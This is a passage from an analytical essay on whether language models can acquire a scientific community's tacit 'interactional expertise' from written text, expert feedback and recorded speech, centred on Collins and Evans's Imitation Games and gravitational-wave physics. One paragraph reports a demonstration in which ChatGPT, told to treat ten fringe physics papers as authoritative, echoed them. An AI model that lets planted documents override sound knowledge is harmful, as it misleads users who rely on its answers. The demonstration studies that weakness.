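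In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) removed these differences by giving everyone the same task. Eight blind and eight sighted people described their thoughts while crossing a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Seven of the blind participants had been blind from birth, though most had some residual vision. New participants then judged the transcripts one at a time. These judges included sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around and sighted people who rarely met anyone blind.

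Arsal and colleagues scored the judges with signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell real accounts from false ones separately from a general tendency to call everyone a pretender. The identification ratio cannot separate the two, but this does not matter when each judge chooses between two players. They concluded that people can acquire the relevant tacit knowledge by immersion in the group that has it. However, their judges could not ask questions, which made the comparison fairer but removed most of the conversation.

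### Does practice teach something that talk cannot?

Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans who co-authored the 2006 experiments, argued with Lima in *The value of practice* (2016) that the experiments measured the judges as much as the pretenders. Colour perceivers wrongly assume that colour-blind people read traffic lights by the position of the lamp. Colour-blind people know this, so a colour-blind judge can ask about traffic lights and wait for the mistake. Colour perceivers have never had to think about what is peculiar to their own vision, so they struggle to find an equally revealing question.

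Collins and Evans agree that the judge matters. They reply that the colour-blind judge knows what colour perceivers believe only because of long contact with them, which is itself interactional expertise. They add that a colour-blind pretender still has to give plausible answers. Both points are fair, but a plausible answer to an easy question doesn't take much expertise. The second physics game is a better reply to Ribeiro and Lima, because everyone answered the same questions from a specialist, and their answers distinguished Collins from the astronomers.

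Ribeiro and Lima also object that Collins didn't learn from talk alone during those years, because he visited the detectors. They distinguish learning from talk alone, learning from talk while close enough to see the work, and learning by doing it. In their view, the kind of immersion determines how well a person can understand a practice, and nobody has produced an example of interactional expertise gained from talk alone.

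Collins and Evans answer that a visitor to a detector sees concrete covers, insulated tubes and screens full of displays, most of which Collins could not read. They can find only one visit where being near the equipment seemed to matter. In Tokyo, Collins's host told him that stray light bouncing off the inside of a detector's tube could not be causing its unexplained noise, because knocking the tube did not affect the output. Gary Sanders, the project manager of LIGO, had believed the stray-light explanation until Collins repeated this argument to him. Collins cannot remember whether he knocked the tube himself, and Sanders certainly hadn't, but this made no difference to the argument.

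This reply is persuasive about practice, and the evidence from the blind players supports it. Seeing the work may speed up learning without being necessary. But the reply also weakens the argument that conversation is needed. If Sanders could learn about the tube from a description, it is not obvious why the description had to be spoken. Collins and Evans themselves suggest that readers of their article may now understand the experiment as well as he did.

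Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, raised a more basic objection about the body. Dreyfus held that nobody can understand a practice without engaging in it. Selinger argued that even Madeleine, Lenat's example of fluency without an able body, had a body with a front and a back, and that people can extrapolate from what their bodies do to activities they have never tried. Collins replied that if there were no limit to such extrapolation, anyone who could do one thing would understand everything, and there would be no specialists. He is right that the argument needs a limit, but every player in every Imitation Game has spent a lifetime seeing, touching or moving about. The games therefore show that people don't need practice in the specialty, but they don't show that people could learn from language without any physical experience.

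In 2020, Collins wrote that he had been too quick to agree with Lenat about bodies. Madeleine had a human brain, which had evolved along with human bodies, whereas a computer does not start with one. Cats and dogs spend their whole lives in human households and never learn to talk, so immersion teaches a language only to a learner with the right kind of brain. Collins still held that a machine with a sufficiently human-like brain could learn from conversation alone, without being able to do any of the things people were discussing. He left open whether it might also need something like human senses.

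### The missing players

The games give fairly strong evidence that people who have been immersed in a group's conversation can often pass as members without sharing the members' abilities, while people who have had little contact with the group are usually found out.

The imitation games provide much less evidence about whether people need live conversation to acquire this expertise, because the players who had heard a lot of talk had also read a lot. Blind people read books by sighted authors, and Collins read physicists' papers and emails as well as having lunch with them. The failed pretenders generally lacked both kinds of exposure. Sighted people who posed as blind had not studied blind people's memoirs at length, and the people without perfect pitch had not studied the subject. None of the games included a group who had read everything they could find but had never spoken with the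 people they were imitating.

The astronomers and astrophysicists come nearest to a test of reading without immersion. The one who did best told Collins that the answers drew on seminars by gravitational-wave researchers, papers read for review and policy committees, and articles at the level of Scientific American. This person had read about the field only as a sideline, had a little contact with its researchers, and got an unconvincing mark, so the result doesn't show how well someone would do after reading systematically. To find out, researchers would have to have outsiders study the field's literature for several years without contact with the specialists, then ask them the same questions as people who had spent those years at the conferences.

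## Could the written record supply what immersion teaches?

The Imitation Games did not include players who had read a field's literature but never met its specialists. Language models come close to being such players, because pretraining exposes them to much of the field's writing but not to its conferences.

Training on the written record could produce interactional expertise, the argument goes, because a model has to pick up some of what a field's writers know and think to predict their text well. That text includes reviews, replies, forum disputes and transcripts as well as papers. Relational tacit knowledge can by definition be written down, and people do eventually write down much of it. Finally, a model trains on far more text than anyone could read, so it can find patterns that a human reader would miss.

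### What prediction rewards

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and then chief scientist of OpenAI, stated the first step of the argument in March 2023. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had suggested to him that a system trained to predict what people write could at best match people. Sutskever disagreed, arguing that a system can predict text really well only if it understands "the underlying reality" that produced the text. People have thoughts, feelings, ideas and ways of doing things, and he thought a system could deduce all of these from next-token prediction.

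A small calculation shows how this might apply to specialists' judgements. Suppose that in a field's referee reports, the words "this result is" lead to "convincing" half the time and to "doubtful" the other half. A model that has learned only these proportions gives each word a probability of one half, so its average penalty is about 0.69. A second model also uses the rest of the report, such as the method and the authors' names, to guess which word is coming. It gives its guess a probability of 0.9 and is right nine times out of ten. Its average penalty is

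−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

Training adjusts the weights to lower the penalty, so it tends to turn the first model into the second without anyone having to specify which methods or authors the referees trust.

But a model cannot lower its penalty by learning an opinion that makes no difference to what anyone writes, so training will not teach it. Even an opinion that does affect the text may affect very little of it. If it bears on one token in a million, the second model's advantage, averaged over the whole corpus, is less than 0.0000004 per token. Training may therefore greatly improve a model's grammar and general knowledge before it improves its grasp of a small specialty at all. Sutskever was describing what very good prediction would require, and he gave no evidence that any particular model predicts specialists that well.

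### More than journal papers

The written record includes more than papers, which seldom reveal specialists' opinions of one another. Some journals and machine-learning conferences publish referees' reports with the authors' replies. Specialists also argue on blogs and forums, where a student who asks a naive question may get an answer that no textbook author thought to include. The expert can tell from the question what needs explaining, which is the usual way to resolve what Collins calls "mismatched saliences".

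Exchanges like these may teach something that polished work does not. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) describes training transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on records of simulated agents interacting in a spatial task. Planning algorithms generated the records. The models that learned from interactions coped better with situations that an expert acting alone would seldom get into. Journal papers likewise tend to show only the approach that worked, while a quarrel shows someone making a mistake and a specialist objecting. The experiment involved no human language or scientific community, so it is only indirect evidence about physicists.

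Experts' words can also reveal more than the experts are able to explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared tacit knowledge that experts articulated themselves with tacit knowledge that language models extracted from the experts' conversations. The extracted knowledge improved the quality of responses more and was better for passing on to novices. So a reader may be able to get tacit knowledge from text in which nobody states it, provided it shapes what people say. However, the models worked from records of conversation, which most fields do not publish. The advantage of the extracted knowledge was also mainly its practical usefulness, and practical know-how is different from a group's shared sense of what to believe.

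Historians, journalists and sociologists also add to the record by writing down things that scientists rarely put in their own papers. Collins, for example, published ten physicists' reasons for ignoring Clapham's paper. Gravitational-wave physics is probably better documented in this respect than most fields, so a model that did well on it might do worse on a specialty that no sociologist had studied.

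The last step in the argument is that models train on far more text than a person could read. Developers train them on trillions of tokens, while someone reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need more than 11,000 years to get through a trillion words. That is enough text to compare how thousands of specialists responded to thousands of papers, but the quantity doesn't help with anything that all the writers left out.

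### Who defends the argument?

Nobody seems to have published a defence of the whole argument, from text prediction to interactional expertise in Collins's strict sense. Several people have defended parts of it, or something close to it.

Sutskever sounded more cautious in November 2025, in his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He still described pretraining data as "like the whole world as projected by people onto text". But he said that a fifteen-year-old, who has seen only a tiny fraction of that data, knows much less than a model, yet knows it more deeply and would not make the mistakes models make. He thought models generalise "dramatically worse than people". If he is right, the amount of text a model has trained on is a poor guide to how well it will handle a specialist's unexpected question.

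Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal state causes all the behaviour that the rule describes. A speaker who understands every sentence containing "blue" because of one underlying state tacitly knows what the word means, while a speaker who memorised the sentences one by one does not. This is a useful reply to the view that a statistical model cannot have tacit knowledge at all. But Davies's definition concerns how a system works inside, whereas Collins's collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, so a model could meet Davies's definition without having picked up any group's judgements.

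*Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), a review of a book by Collins, came closer to disputing the need for immersion. Baum wrote that advanced AI could probably manage with relatively limited interaction, though he thought the matter hard to resolve. He cited a survey he had run about a decade earlier, in which most of the experts on artificial general intelligence said that a minimal text or voice connection would probably be enough. But the survey asked them to compare this with a physical or virtual robot body, so it is evidence of what they thought about bodies, on which Collins largely agreed with them. It doesn't settle whether they thought immersion was needed, because a machine that chats by text might still be taking part in conversation.

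Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues accept that models absorb a great deal from human culture, but they think it is a mistake to regard them primarily as intelligent agents. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they compare large models with writing, print and internet search, which let people use information that others have accumulated. On this view, the written record might contain specialists' judgements, and a model might reproduce them without being anything like a member of the specialty.

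How much a machine can learn from reading may also depend on the field. *Faking versus making* guesses that it can get further in mathematics, where logic leads from existing theorems to new ones, than in fields where authorities disagree and results accepted today may later turn out to be wrong.

### What Collins concedes

Collins offers some of the best support for the view that the written record could supply what immersion teaches. He says that "language contains practice", the idea behind the strong interactional hypothesis, so a learner who has only language is not ruled out from the start.

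Collins also thinks that language models come closer to reproducing socialization than any earlier kind of AI. In the 1980s, programmers built "expert systems" by interviewing experts and turning their answers into rules. These rules left out whatever the experts could not state, and they went out of date unless somebody rewrote them. A neural network finds patterns in text by itself. Collins calls this "implicit supervision" because people put the patterns there when they wrote the text, even though nobody corrects the machine directly. His remaining objection is that the models get all their socialization from the internet and none from human societies.

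Collins and Thorne go further for established science, accepting that statistical analysis of published literature and the internet can mimic the results of belonging to an expert group. They expect the difference between mimicking and belonging to show at the research frontier, where much more depends on talk.

These concessions greatly narrow the dispute. Both sides now agree that a machine can learn a good deal of a group's tacit knowledge from the group's language, and they disagree about whether written language is enough. Collins and Evans mean spoken language, which they regard as a form of social interaction. But forum quarrels and published replies are social interaction too. To exclude writing, Collins needs to show that it lacks something speech has.

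*More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts language models' failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to the sources of the models' information. If that is right, better sources should at least reduce the failures, and some of those sources could be written.

### What models have learned from text alone

Colour-blind people's success in the Imitation Game suggested that people can learn colour talk without normal colour vision. Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for something similar in models trained only on text. They compared the models' internal representations of colour words with a standard map of colours, in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. Words for similar-looking colours tended to be close together in the models as well. The match was better for warm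 colours than for cool ones.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations. The ratings correlated with people's in all six datasets, and they reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral that psychologists use to represent pitch.

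Both studies show that text contains a surprising amount of information about things the models have never perceived. But they test models on facts about ordinary perception rather than on a specialist community's judgement. Neither study let a suspicious colour perceiver choose what to ask a model.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu et al., 2025, Nature Human Behaviour) found a limit to this kind of learning. The study compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings. The models came closest to people on features such as whether a word is pleasant or emotionally arousing. They did worse on how much people experience a thing through the senses, and worst on how much people act on it with parts of the body, such as the hands or feet. Models also trained on images did better on features related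 to vision.

The people in this study rated everyday words, so it also tests shared human experience rather than specialist judgement. Its results might matter more for wine tasting than for gravitational-wave theory. Even in a practical field, a speaker whose ratings match poorly could still pass as an expert. Blind players answered questions about tennis convincingly though they had not watched it as adults, but they had hands and feet and had spent years talking with people who could see.

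A third line of work tests something closer to expertise. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) tested models and neuroscientists on pairs of abstracts from a neuroscience journal. Each pair contained a genuine abstract and a copy in which the researchers had changed the results but not the background or methods. The neuroscientists picked the one they thought was genuine, and the researchers counted the abstract to which a model assigned the higher probability as its choice. The models averaged 81% accuracy and the 171 human experts 63%. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so they were also using the background and methods.

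The models in this study date from 2022 and 2023, and current ones are far more capable. Their age matters less than usual here, because the question is what a model can learn from text at all. The versions with further training for chat did worse than those without it, so the ability cannot have come from human raters.

The task mostly tests whether a model can guess facts before reading about them. It also reflects a little of the field's judgement, because referees had already decided that the genuine results were worth publishing. But both abstracts in a pair described the same experiment, so choosing between them did not require judging whether the experiment was worth doing or whether its authors were credible. A model could therefore score very well and still take Clapham's paper seriously.

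### What never gets written down

Defenders of immersion can accept all these results and reply that the written record leaves out the most important things. Scientists drop most of their ideas without writing them up. They seldom publish failed attempts, and they tell colleagues in conversation which groups they don't trust.

More generally, *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) points out that writers tend to omit what they and their readers already know, and argues that this probably limits how much social common sense a model can learn from text. Physicists who all think a journal is worthless, for example, have no need to say so in print. The paper offered this to explain why models were then struggling with social reasoning, but did not test it directly. Models have changed a great deal since, but people still leave out the obvious when they write for their peers.

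Some of the missing material leaves traces in the written record. Researchers cite a journal less often when they have a low opinion of it, and a method disappears from later papers after enough failed attempts. A model can learn from these omissions, but it may not be able to tell whether people stopped writing about something because they found a fatal flaw, ran out of money or lost interest.

The public record can also lack something because somebody wrote it in private, rather than because nobody wrote it down. Physicists carried out much of their discussion of the first gravitational wave by email. Those emails are part of the written record, but the public can't read most of them. If a model lacks them, that is a problem of access and not evidence about whether text is enough. The conversations over coffee are better evidence for Collins, because even access to every document wouldn't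 recover a remark that left no trace in any of them.

### Frequency and relevance

Another reply is that a model may learn the wrong thing from the right text, because how often people write something is a poor guide to how much it matters. Collins showed how crude prediction can be by typing a few sentences about an invented country called "typlop grubston". His word processor soon offered to complete the name.

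Collins and Thorne object to letting statistics stand in for physicists' judgement. Their worry is that a model that simply counted opinions would give the most weight to whoever wrote the most. Most published papers have hardly any influence, and people with fringe views are often the most prolific writers on the internet.

A language model estimates how likely a word is given everything that comes before it, so its answer need not match the most common claim in its training text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus contains 1,000 pages about whether relativity is wrong. Opponents of the theory wrote 900 of them, and all 900 say it is wrong. Physicists wrote the other 100, and 99 of those say it is not. About 90% of all the pages then say that relativity is wrong, but only 1% of the physicists' pages do. A model that can tell the two kinds of page apart can give the physicists'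 answer when it is continuing a physicist's text, however many pages the opponents write.

An old example from Collins's book on AI shows the same dependence on who is writing. Baum describes how Collins used Google Translate to translate the cricketing phrase "I field at short leg" into other languages and back. It came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers play cricket, but came back from Chinese as "I'm on short legs". The phrase is rare in the world's text, but the software could handle it in languages where people write about cricket. Translation software has improved greatly since.

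Collins partly anticipates this answer. He accepts that a model can recognize writing styles and associate them with an author, and that statistics might separate mainstream views from outlying ones. But he objects that there is "no guarantee" that the statistical divisions will match the social ones. That's true, but it leaves open how often they do match. Ginsparg's software, which could spot cranks by their vocabulary and style, didn't flag Weber's late work because Weber was a physicist and wrote like one. To separate him from his colleagues, a model would have to use what they wrote, or stopped writing, about him.

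The objection is stronger for ideas that are too new to have a following. Collins and Thorne say that physicists will give even a wild idea a brief hearing, especially if it comes from someone who has earned their respect. Their example is Weber's claim that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed. Little had been written about the claim at first, but plenty had been written about Weber, so a model could have found a reason to take the claim seriously. It would have found no such reason if the same claim had come from a graduate student whom only her colleagues knew to be careful.

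Open disputes are harder to assess. Collins and Thorne expect the statistics of the written record to be haphazard while specialists are still arguing. A model that gave mixed answers during such a dispute might represent the field quite accurately. An interactional expert would also know who was on which side and whose doubts other specialists took seriously, but it is much less certain that a model could learn this from the text.

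### The newborn who can read

Collins argued that text would not be enough for any learner, using the example of an imaginary baby who can read and has access to the whole internet but has no family.

The experiment shows that an argument about missing socialization, like Collins's, need not depend on whether machines are conscious. But his claim that the baby would fail is a guess, and there are reasons to doubt it.

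The baby's ability to read also causes a problem. In Collins's account, children learn their native language from their families, along with the idea that things have stable names. A baby who understands what it reads already has much of what its family was supposed to provide. If the baby can only recognise the letters, it has to work out the language from the text. Collins agrees that models manage this, so he cannot assume it is impossible.

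The baby is also a poor stand-in for a model because it can read so little. Collins says that we have no idea what it would choose to read, whereas a model would take in everything. A baby that started with conspiracy theories might well end up confused, but this would illustrate the danger of a small and unlucky sample. A learner with all the text could notice that people who write about vaccine plots and people who run vaccine trials form different groups, and that the trial researchers' claims agree with a much larger body of other work.

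The internet is disorderly as a whole, but parts of it are highly organised, so Collins's claim that it has "no well-organised substance" for a learner to find is too sweeping. Luo and colleagues' models could not have predicted neuroscience results if the literature had no order. Collins and Thorne themselves expect models to give sound answers where the written record reflects a near-consensus. The difficulty for a learner is finding out which parts of the internet are organised.

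Families and research groups help with that difficulty by limiting what a newcomer hears. Collins's baby has no guidance about what to read, so even if it failed, the lack of guidance might be the reason, not the lack of conversation. Somebody could give it a good library instead of the whole internet, much as developers filter pretraining text. The experiment would support the need for immersion only if the baby still failed with that library, and Collins does not consider that case.

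## Do expert feedback and recorded speech amount to immersion?

Collins's imaginary baby learns from the internet with nobody to correct it. A commercial language model starts in much the same way, but its developers then pay people to correct it, many of them now doctors, lawyers and scientists. Some of its training text also began as speech. It may therefore no longer be accurate to say that models learn without immersion.

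### Correction after reading

Collins calls this kind of correction "retrospective socialisation". Families teach children before they can read, but a model is trained on text first, and people then try to add what a family would have taught it. Collins describes the programmers as surrogate parents. One of his examples comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. An early version of the model answered a question about making a bomb with an overview of the steps, but the corrected version refused. He also mentions workers in Kenya who labelled toxic text for OpenAI.

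Collins suggests that Kenyan workers could do this job for users elsewhere because very different societies share many basic moral judgements. Specialist judgements are not so widely shared. Someone can recognise hate speech without knowing whether gravitational-wave physicists still believe a particular result. For retrospective socialisation to give a model interactional expertise, at least some of the corrections have to come from people who know the specialty from the inside.

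Collins was writing about morality, and the order of events matters less for specialist knowledge. Physics students also read textbooks for years before they join a research group whose members correct them. Collins accepts that people learn from correction all their lives, but he says they already have "the basic building blocks of truth and consistency" to support it. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) reports a related argument by Collins, Thorne and two colleagues. They think people acquire a "classroom sensibility" early in life, which includes knowing when to admit uncertainty, while models tend to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis. But people who mark a model's answers can give credit for admitting uncertainty, so it seems correction could at least partly teach this.

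### What the specialists do

Mercor, one of the main suppliers of specialists, recruits professionals to produce training data. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, it hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from 2026, gives the company's own more recent figures: over 100,000 experts in its network, more than $4 million a day in payments and an average rate of $111 an hour. At that rate, $4 million pays for about 36,000 hours, or 18 years of full-time work for one person. Some specialists earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

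The Verge and New York Magazine described the work in a feature that also appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). A writer whom the feature calls Katya joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They made up questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours. Other specialists rank a model's answers. Dagens PS reports that some write clinical cases and legal questions hard enough to make the model fail, and then correct its answer.

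Rubrics, or lists of criteria for judging work, are the newest form of expert feedback. Chatbots trained on people's ratings sounded clever but were still unreliable. A computer could check whether code ran, but nobody had an equivalent test for a financial analysis. AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write down the criteria for good work.

A rubric becomes a training signal when another model uses it to mark answers. For example, a physicist might write three criteria for marking answers to the question of what noise a detector would avoid by being underground. An answer gets 3 points for naming ripples in the ground as the main source, 2 for saying that the problem is worst at low frequencies, and 1 for clear wording. Collins's answer in his second Imitation Game named wind as the main source, so it could get at most 3 of the 6 points, or a score of 0.5. Training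 then favours higher-scoring answers, as it does on automatically checked tasks.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that this worked significantly better than training on a single overall rating of each answer. *Autorubric* (2026) gives a better idea of what a model learns from a rubric. In a small training run on 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria on average, the average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 before falling back. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still failed some about content and facts. The prompts tested how well a model follows complicated instructions, so the result only hints at what would happen in specialist fields. But if a model picked up a specialty's manner faster than its judgement, outsiders would find it especially hard to tell that its judgement was lacking.

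Rubrics, the newer method, may also be worse than rankings at teaching a model tacit knowledge. An expert can prefer one answer to another without being able to say why, and a model trained on thousands of such choices may pick up the reason anyway. A rubric contains only what the expert could put into words, and the expert systems of the 1980s had the same problem. The comparison with those systems isn't exact, because a model trained with rubrics still learns from whole answers and the marker has to interpret each criterion.

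### Feedback compared with an apprenticeship

An apprentice in a research group gets corrections from people who do the work. Only some of a model's trainers fit this description. Mercor's *Mathematics Domain Expert* advertisement on jobRxiv asks for practising specialists to write the solutions and proofs that define what "correct" looks like. But its *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* advertisement offers $50 to $60 an hour to postgraduate students, or people with two or three years' experience, to write research questions and answers for training models.

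Sometimes the corrections come from an AI. Mint reports that Mercor has caught contractors using AI to criticise the AI. Researchers also do this openly. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to pose as a senior expert with more than 15 years in the field and write up to ten yes-or-no criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a small model on health questions using machine-written criteria. When marked against criteria written by experts, that model scored higher than one trained on criteria from another automatic method. So machine-written criteria can be useful, but a model posing as a physicist cannot supply an opinion that physicists have never written down.

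Collins worries about who controls the corrections. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, point out that anyone who can remove bad material from a model's answers can also add it. They gave a version of ChatGPT ten fringe physics papers on a topic and told it to treat them as authoritative, and its answers followed the papers. They changed the model's documents and instructions, not its weights, so the demonstration is only weak evidence about training. Still, an apprentice who got bad advice from one physicist would soon hear otherwise from the rest of the group, but a model has no such protection if one company chooses all its trainers.

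Apprentices can also ask questions. Collins's best moment with Barish came when Collins asked whether the prototype had been power-recycled and learned from the answer how physicists classify noise. A model in training answers and gets back a score or a better answer, but it usually cannot ask the expert what was wrong, or argue. The expert does learn from the model's mistake what needed saying. This partly solves Collins's problem of "mismatched saliences", but only while experts can find mistakes. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for the company Surge AI, described writing problems he was convinced no model would solve for two years, then watching ChatGPT answer in half an hour.

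Unlike a model, an apprentice hopes to become a member of the group, but this difference is easy to overstate. Collins had no prospect of a job with the physicists either, and a training penalty can change a model's behaviour without any fear of embarrassment. Membership matters more for the access it gives, because people are franker with someone they know and expect to see again. Katya did not know whose model she was training, and her project stopped two days after she started. Mercor also promises in its advertisement for generalists that the work will involve no confidential information, which rules out part of what colleagues tell one another in private.

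Finally, a research group corrects its apprentices according to its current beliefs. Expert feedback can be fairly current too, but it arrives in batches. In *APTER* (2026), specialists in a field build a shared framework of criteria, merge the ones that overlap and clarify the ambiguous ones. They update the framework only between training runs. The framework is closer to a group's view than one contractor's opinion would be, but it suits settled standards better than ongoing disputes, in which two good physicists might write opposite criteria for the same question.

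So expert feedback gives a model some of what an apprentice gets, particularly correction by people who know the work, but much less of the conversation. Most of the tasks these reports describe require a diagnosis, a proof or a piece of legal reasoning, and a specialist could spend weeks on them without ever telling the model whose results colleagues have stopped believing.

### What speech could add

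Collins and Thorne give two reasons why models miss the spoken discussion that shapes new science: models make little use of speech, and nobody invites them to the meetings. The first reason is becoming less true. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos and used the text to train GPT-4. A recorded seminar can include a sceptical question from the audience and the speaker's unprepared reply, neither of which would appear in the paper. A transcript loses the tone of voice, but a model that processes sound directly can retain it.

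The second reason still holds for most research groups. Speakers at a public seminar know that strangers may be listening, so they will probably keep their opinion of a rival's data for private conversation. Recordings of private meetings would contain more of those opinions, but even with better speech recognition, a group would still have to agree to make the recordings and share them.

Different kinds of speech resemble an apprenticeship to different degrees:

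| Source of speech | Who corrects the model? | Can it ask back? | Is its place in the group at stake? | Does it get the group's current view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded talks and podcasts | Nobody, though it can learn from speakers correcting one another | No | No | Only what people will say in public, up to the date of the recording |
| Transcripts of private meetings | Nobody, as above | No | No | Mostly, until the transcripts stop |
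| Live meetings, with memory between them | Any member who takes the trouble | Yes | Somewhat, since members can stop inviting it | Yes, while it keeps attending |

Live meetings come closest to what Collins did, but they require a model to remember them. In 2024, Collins found it strange that ChatGPT kept nothing from a conversation once it ended, since the great advantage of neural networks over expert systems was that they could keep up with a changing society. A referee objected that newer models updated themselves continually, and Collins reasonably asked how they did it.

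Chatbots with memory commonly save notes or past conversations and look them up later, without changing the model's weights. It is unclear whether this counts as learning a group's ways. A visitor who had to consult a notebook before every remark would not seem very fluent, but a model can consult its notes in seconds. Notes would also be well suited to recording the kind of knowledge about people that Collins lost when he stopped going to most meetings. A model with a good record of the previous year's meetings could look up what each person argued and how their colleagues responded.

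Collins and Thorne accept that speech could give models more of the tacit knowledge that science depends on, but they think this "would be a dangerous development". Research groups control who takes part in their discussions. If developers fed models a continual stream of speech from everywhere, Collins and Thorne think nobody could correct so much material afterwards. This is a good argument against recording everyone, but it doesn't rule out recording one carefully chosen group, whose members would already have done the filtering.

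### A year in one research group

Collins and Thorne consider a model that joins the gravitational-wave physicists. Like Collins, it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, so they conclude that a model needs structured exposure, learning the ways of the wider group before those of the narrower one. They also see a scientific opportunity, because researchers could raise a model in different ways that would be unethical to try on a child.

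They do not set out an experiment, but the earlier Imitation Games suggest one. Researchers could take several copies of the same model and give each a different year:

- One copy reads everything the specialty publishes during the year, including recordings of public talks.
- Another gets the same material, plus transcripts of one group's meetings and copies of its emails, but cannot speak.
- A third gets all of that and also takes part, asking questions and hearing the answers.
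- A fourth does the same as the third, after a period of taking part in general physics seminars and tutorials.

At the end of the year, a physicist from elsewhere in the specialty would set new questions for the copies, for some members of the specialty and for physicists from neighbouring fields. Other specialists would mark the shuffled answers, as they did for Collins. These markers should come from outside the group that hosted the model, because a copy could impress its hosts by repeating their own gossip. Some questions should cover matters on which opinion had changed during the year. Others should cover whose claims deserve credit, which Collins left out of his games. The researchers could also show each copy new papers and have it predict which ones the specialists would bother to read.

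If the copy that only read did as well as the others, the written record would be enough, at least for that specialty. If the silent listener beat the reader but matched the participant, learners would need something from specialists' talk that is missing from their publications, but they would not need to join in. Collins's position predicts that the participant would do best. The fourth copy would test whether the general apprenticeship matters. The astronomers' poor marks in Collins's second game are some reason to doubt that it matters most.

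The experiment would have its own problems. Physicists might speak less freely with a model in the room, and Collins had years to win their trust. A year is also short by Collins and Evans's standards. The researchers would need several groups, because running more copies in the same group would do little to rule out chance results when every copy hears the same conversations. If the model failed, they could not easily tell whether it lacked socialization or just had a poor memory system.

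## How do language models fare when specialists question them?

Nobody appears to have placed a language model in a research group for a year, but specialists, including Collins, have questioned models in simpler ways. In their paper on ChatGPT and fringe physics, Collins and colleagues briefly describe giving a panel of models two prompts that Collins wrote about gravitational waves.

### Two prompts about gravitational waves

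One prompt was about whether interferometers can detect a symmetrical "breathing" wave. An ordinary gravitational wave stretches space in one direction while squeezing it at right angles, so one of LIGO's two arms gets longer as the other gets shorter. A breathing wave would stretch or squeeze space equally in every direction perpendicular to its path. If it came from straight overhead, both arms would change by the same amount, and the detector would register nothing because it measures only the difference between their lengths. If it came along the line of one arm, only the other arm would change, and the detector could in principle respond.

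Most of the answers were bland descriptions of how detectors like LIGO work. According to some, such a wave would be undetectable. Others contained what Collins and colleagues call bizarre suggestions, which they think the models made because they lack the outlook that comes from working with the experiment. People who work with it know that nobody can turn a large interferometer to face a wave, and that nobody knows in advance when or from where one will arrive.

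The other prompt was a request for a paper, to be submitted to a physics journal, on an impossible discovery: LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into each other. A neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, because the matter inside it could not hold up the extra weight. Only one or two of the models pointed this out.

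None of them pointed out that LIGO could not have detected the pair. Two bodies that spiral together give off waves of rising frequency until they merge, and heavier pairs merge at lower frequencies. A standard approximation for the frequency at the end of the spiral is 4,400 hertz divided by the total mass in solar masses. The total here is 1,010, which gives about 4 hertz, and LIGO picks up very little below about 10 hertz. LIGO's software works out the masses by comparing its data with a bank of predicted signals, and Collins and colleagues say the bank would not include one at such a low frequency.

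Overlooking the limit on a neutron star's weight suggests that the model either lacked the physics or failed to use it, since the limit is in any textbook on the subject. Missing the frequency is mostly the same kind of error, because the calculation takes one line. Knowing about the bank of predicted signals is closer to knowing how the community works, and a regular at LIGO's meetings would have heard about it constantly. The suggestions that overlooked how the detectors operate are the best candidates for errors caused by a lack of immersion, although a careful reader could work out from the four-kilometre length of LIGO's arms that they don't swivel.

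None of these errors concerns whose results to trust, which is the knowledge Collins can most plausibly argue is missing from text. His prompts therefore don't test the models where his theory most clearly predicts they will fail.

The impossible discovery is also an ambiguous test of what a model knows, because the prompt stated the detection as a fact and asked for a paper about it. A model that knew the detection was impossible might still have written the paper, since developers train models to do what users ask. Asking the same models afterwards whether LIGO could have detected such a pair would have helped to show whether they didn't know or were following the prompt. Collins and colleagues report no such follow-up. They also don't name the models or say how many there were, and they didn't give the prompts to any physicists for comparison. They concede that the failures are "perhaps,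 not so surprising", since the prompts took some expertise to write and lie outside mainstream discussion.

The prompts are good evidence of Collins's own ability, much like his question to Barish about power recycling.

### A panel of superconductivity experts

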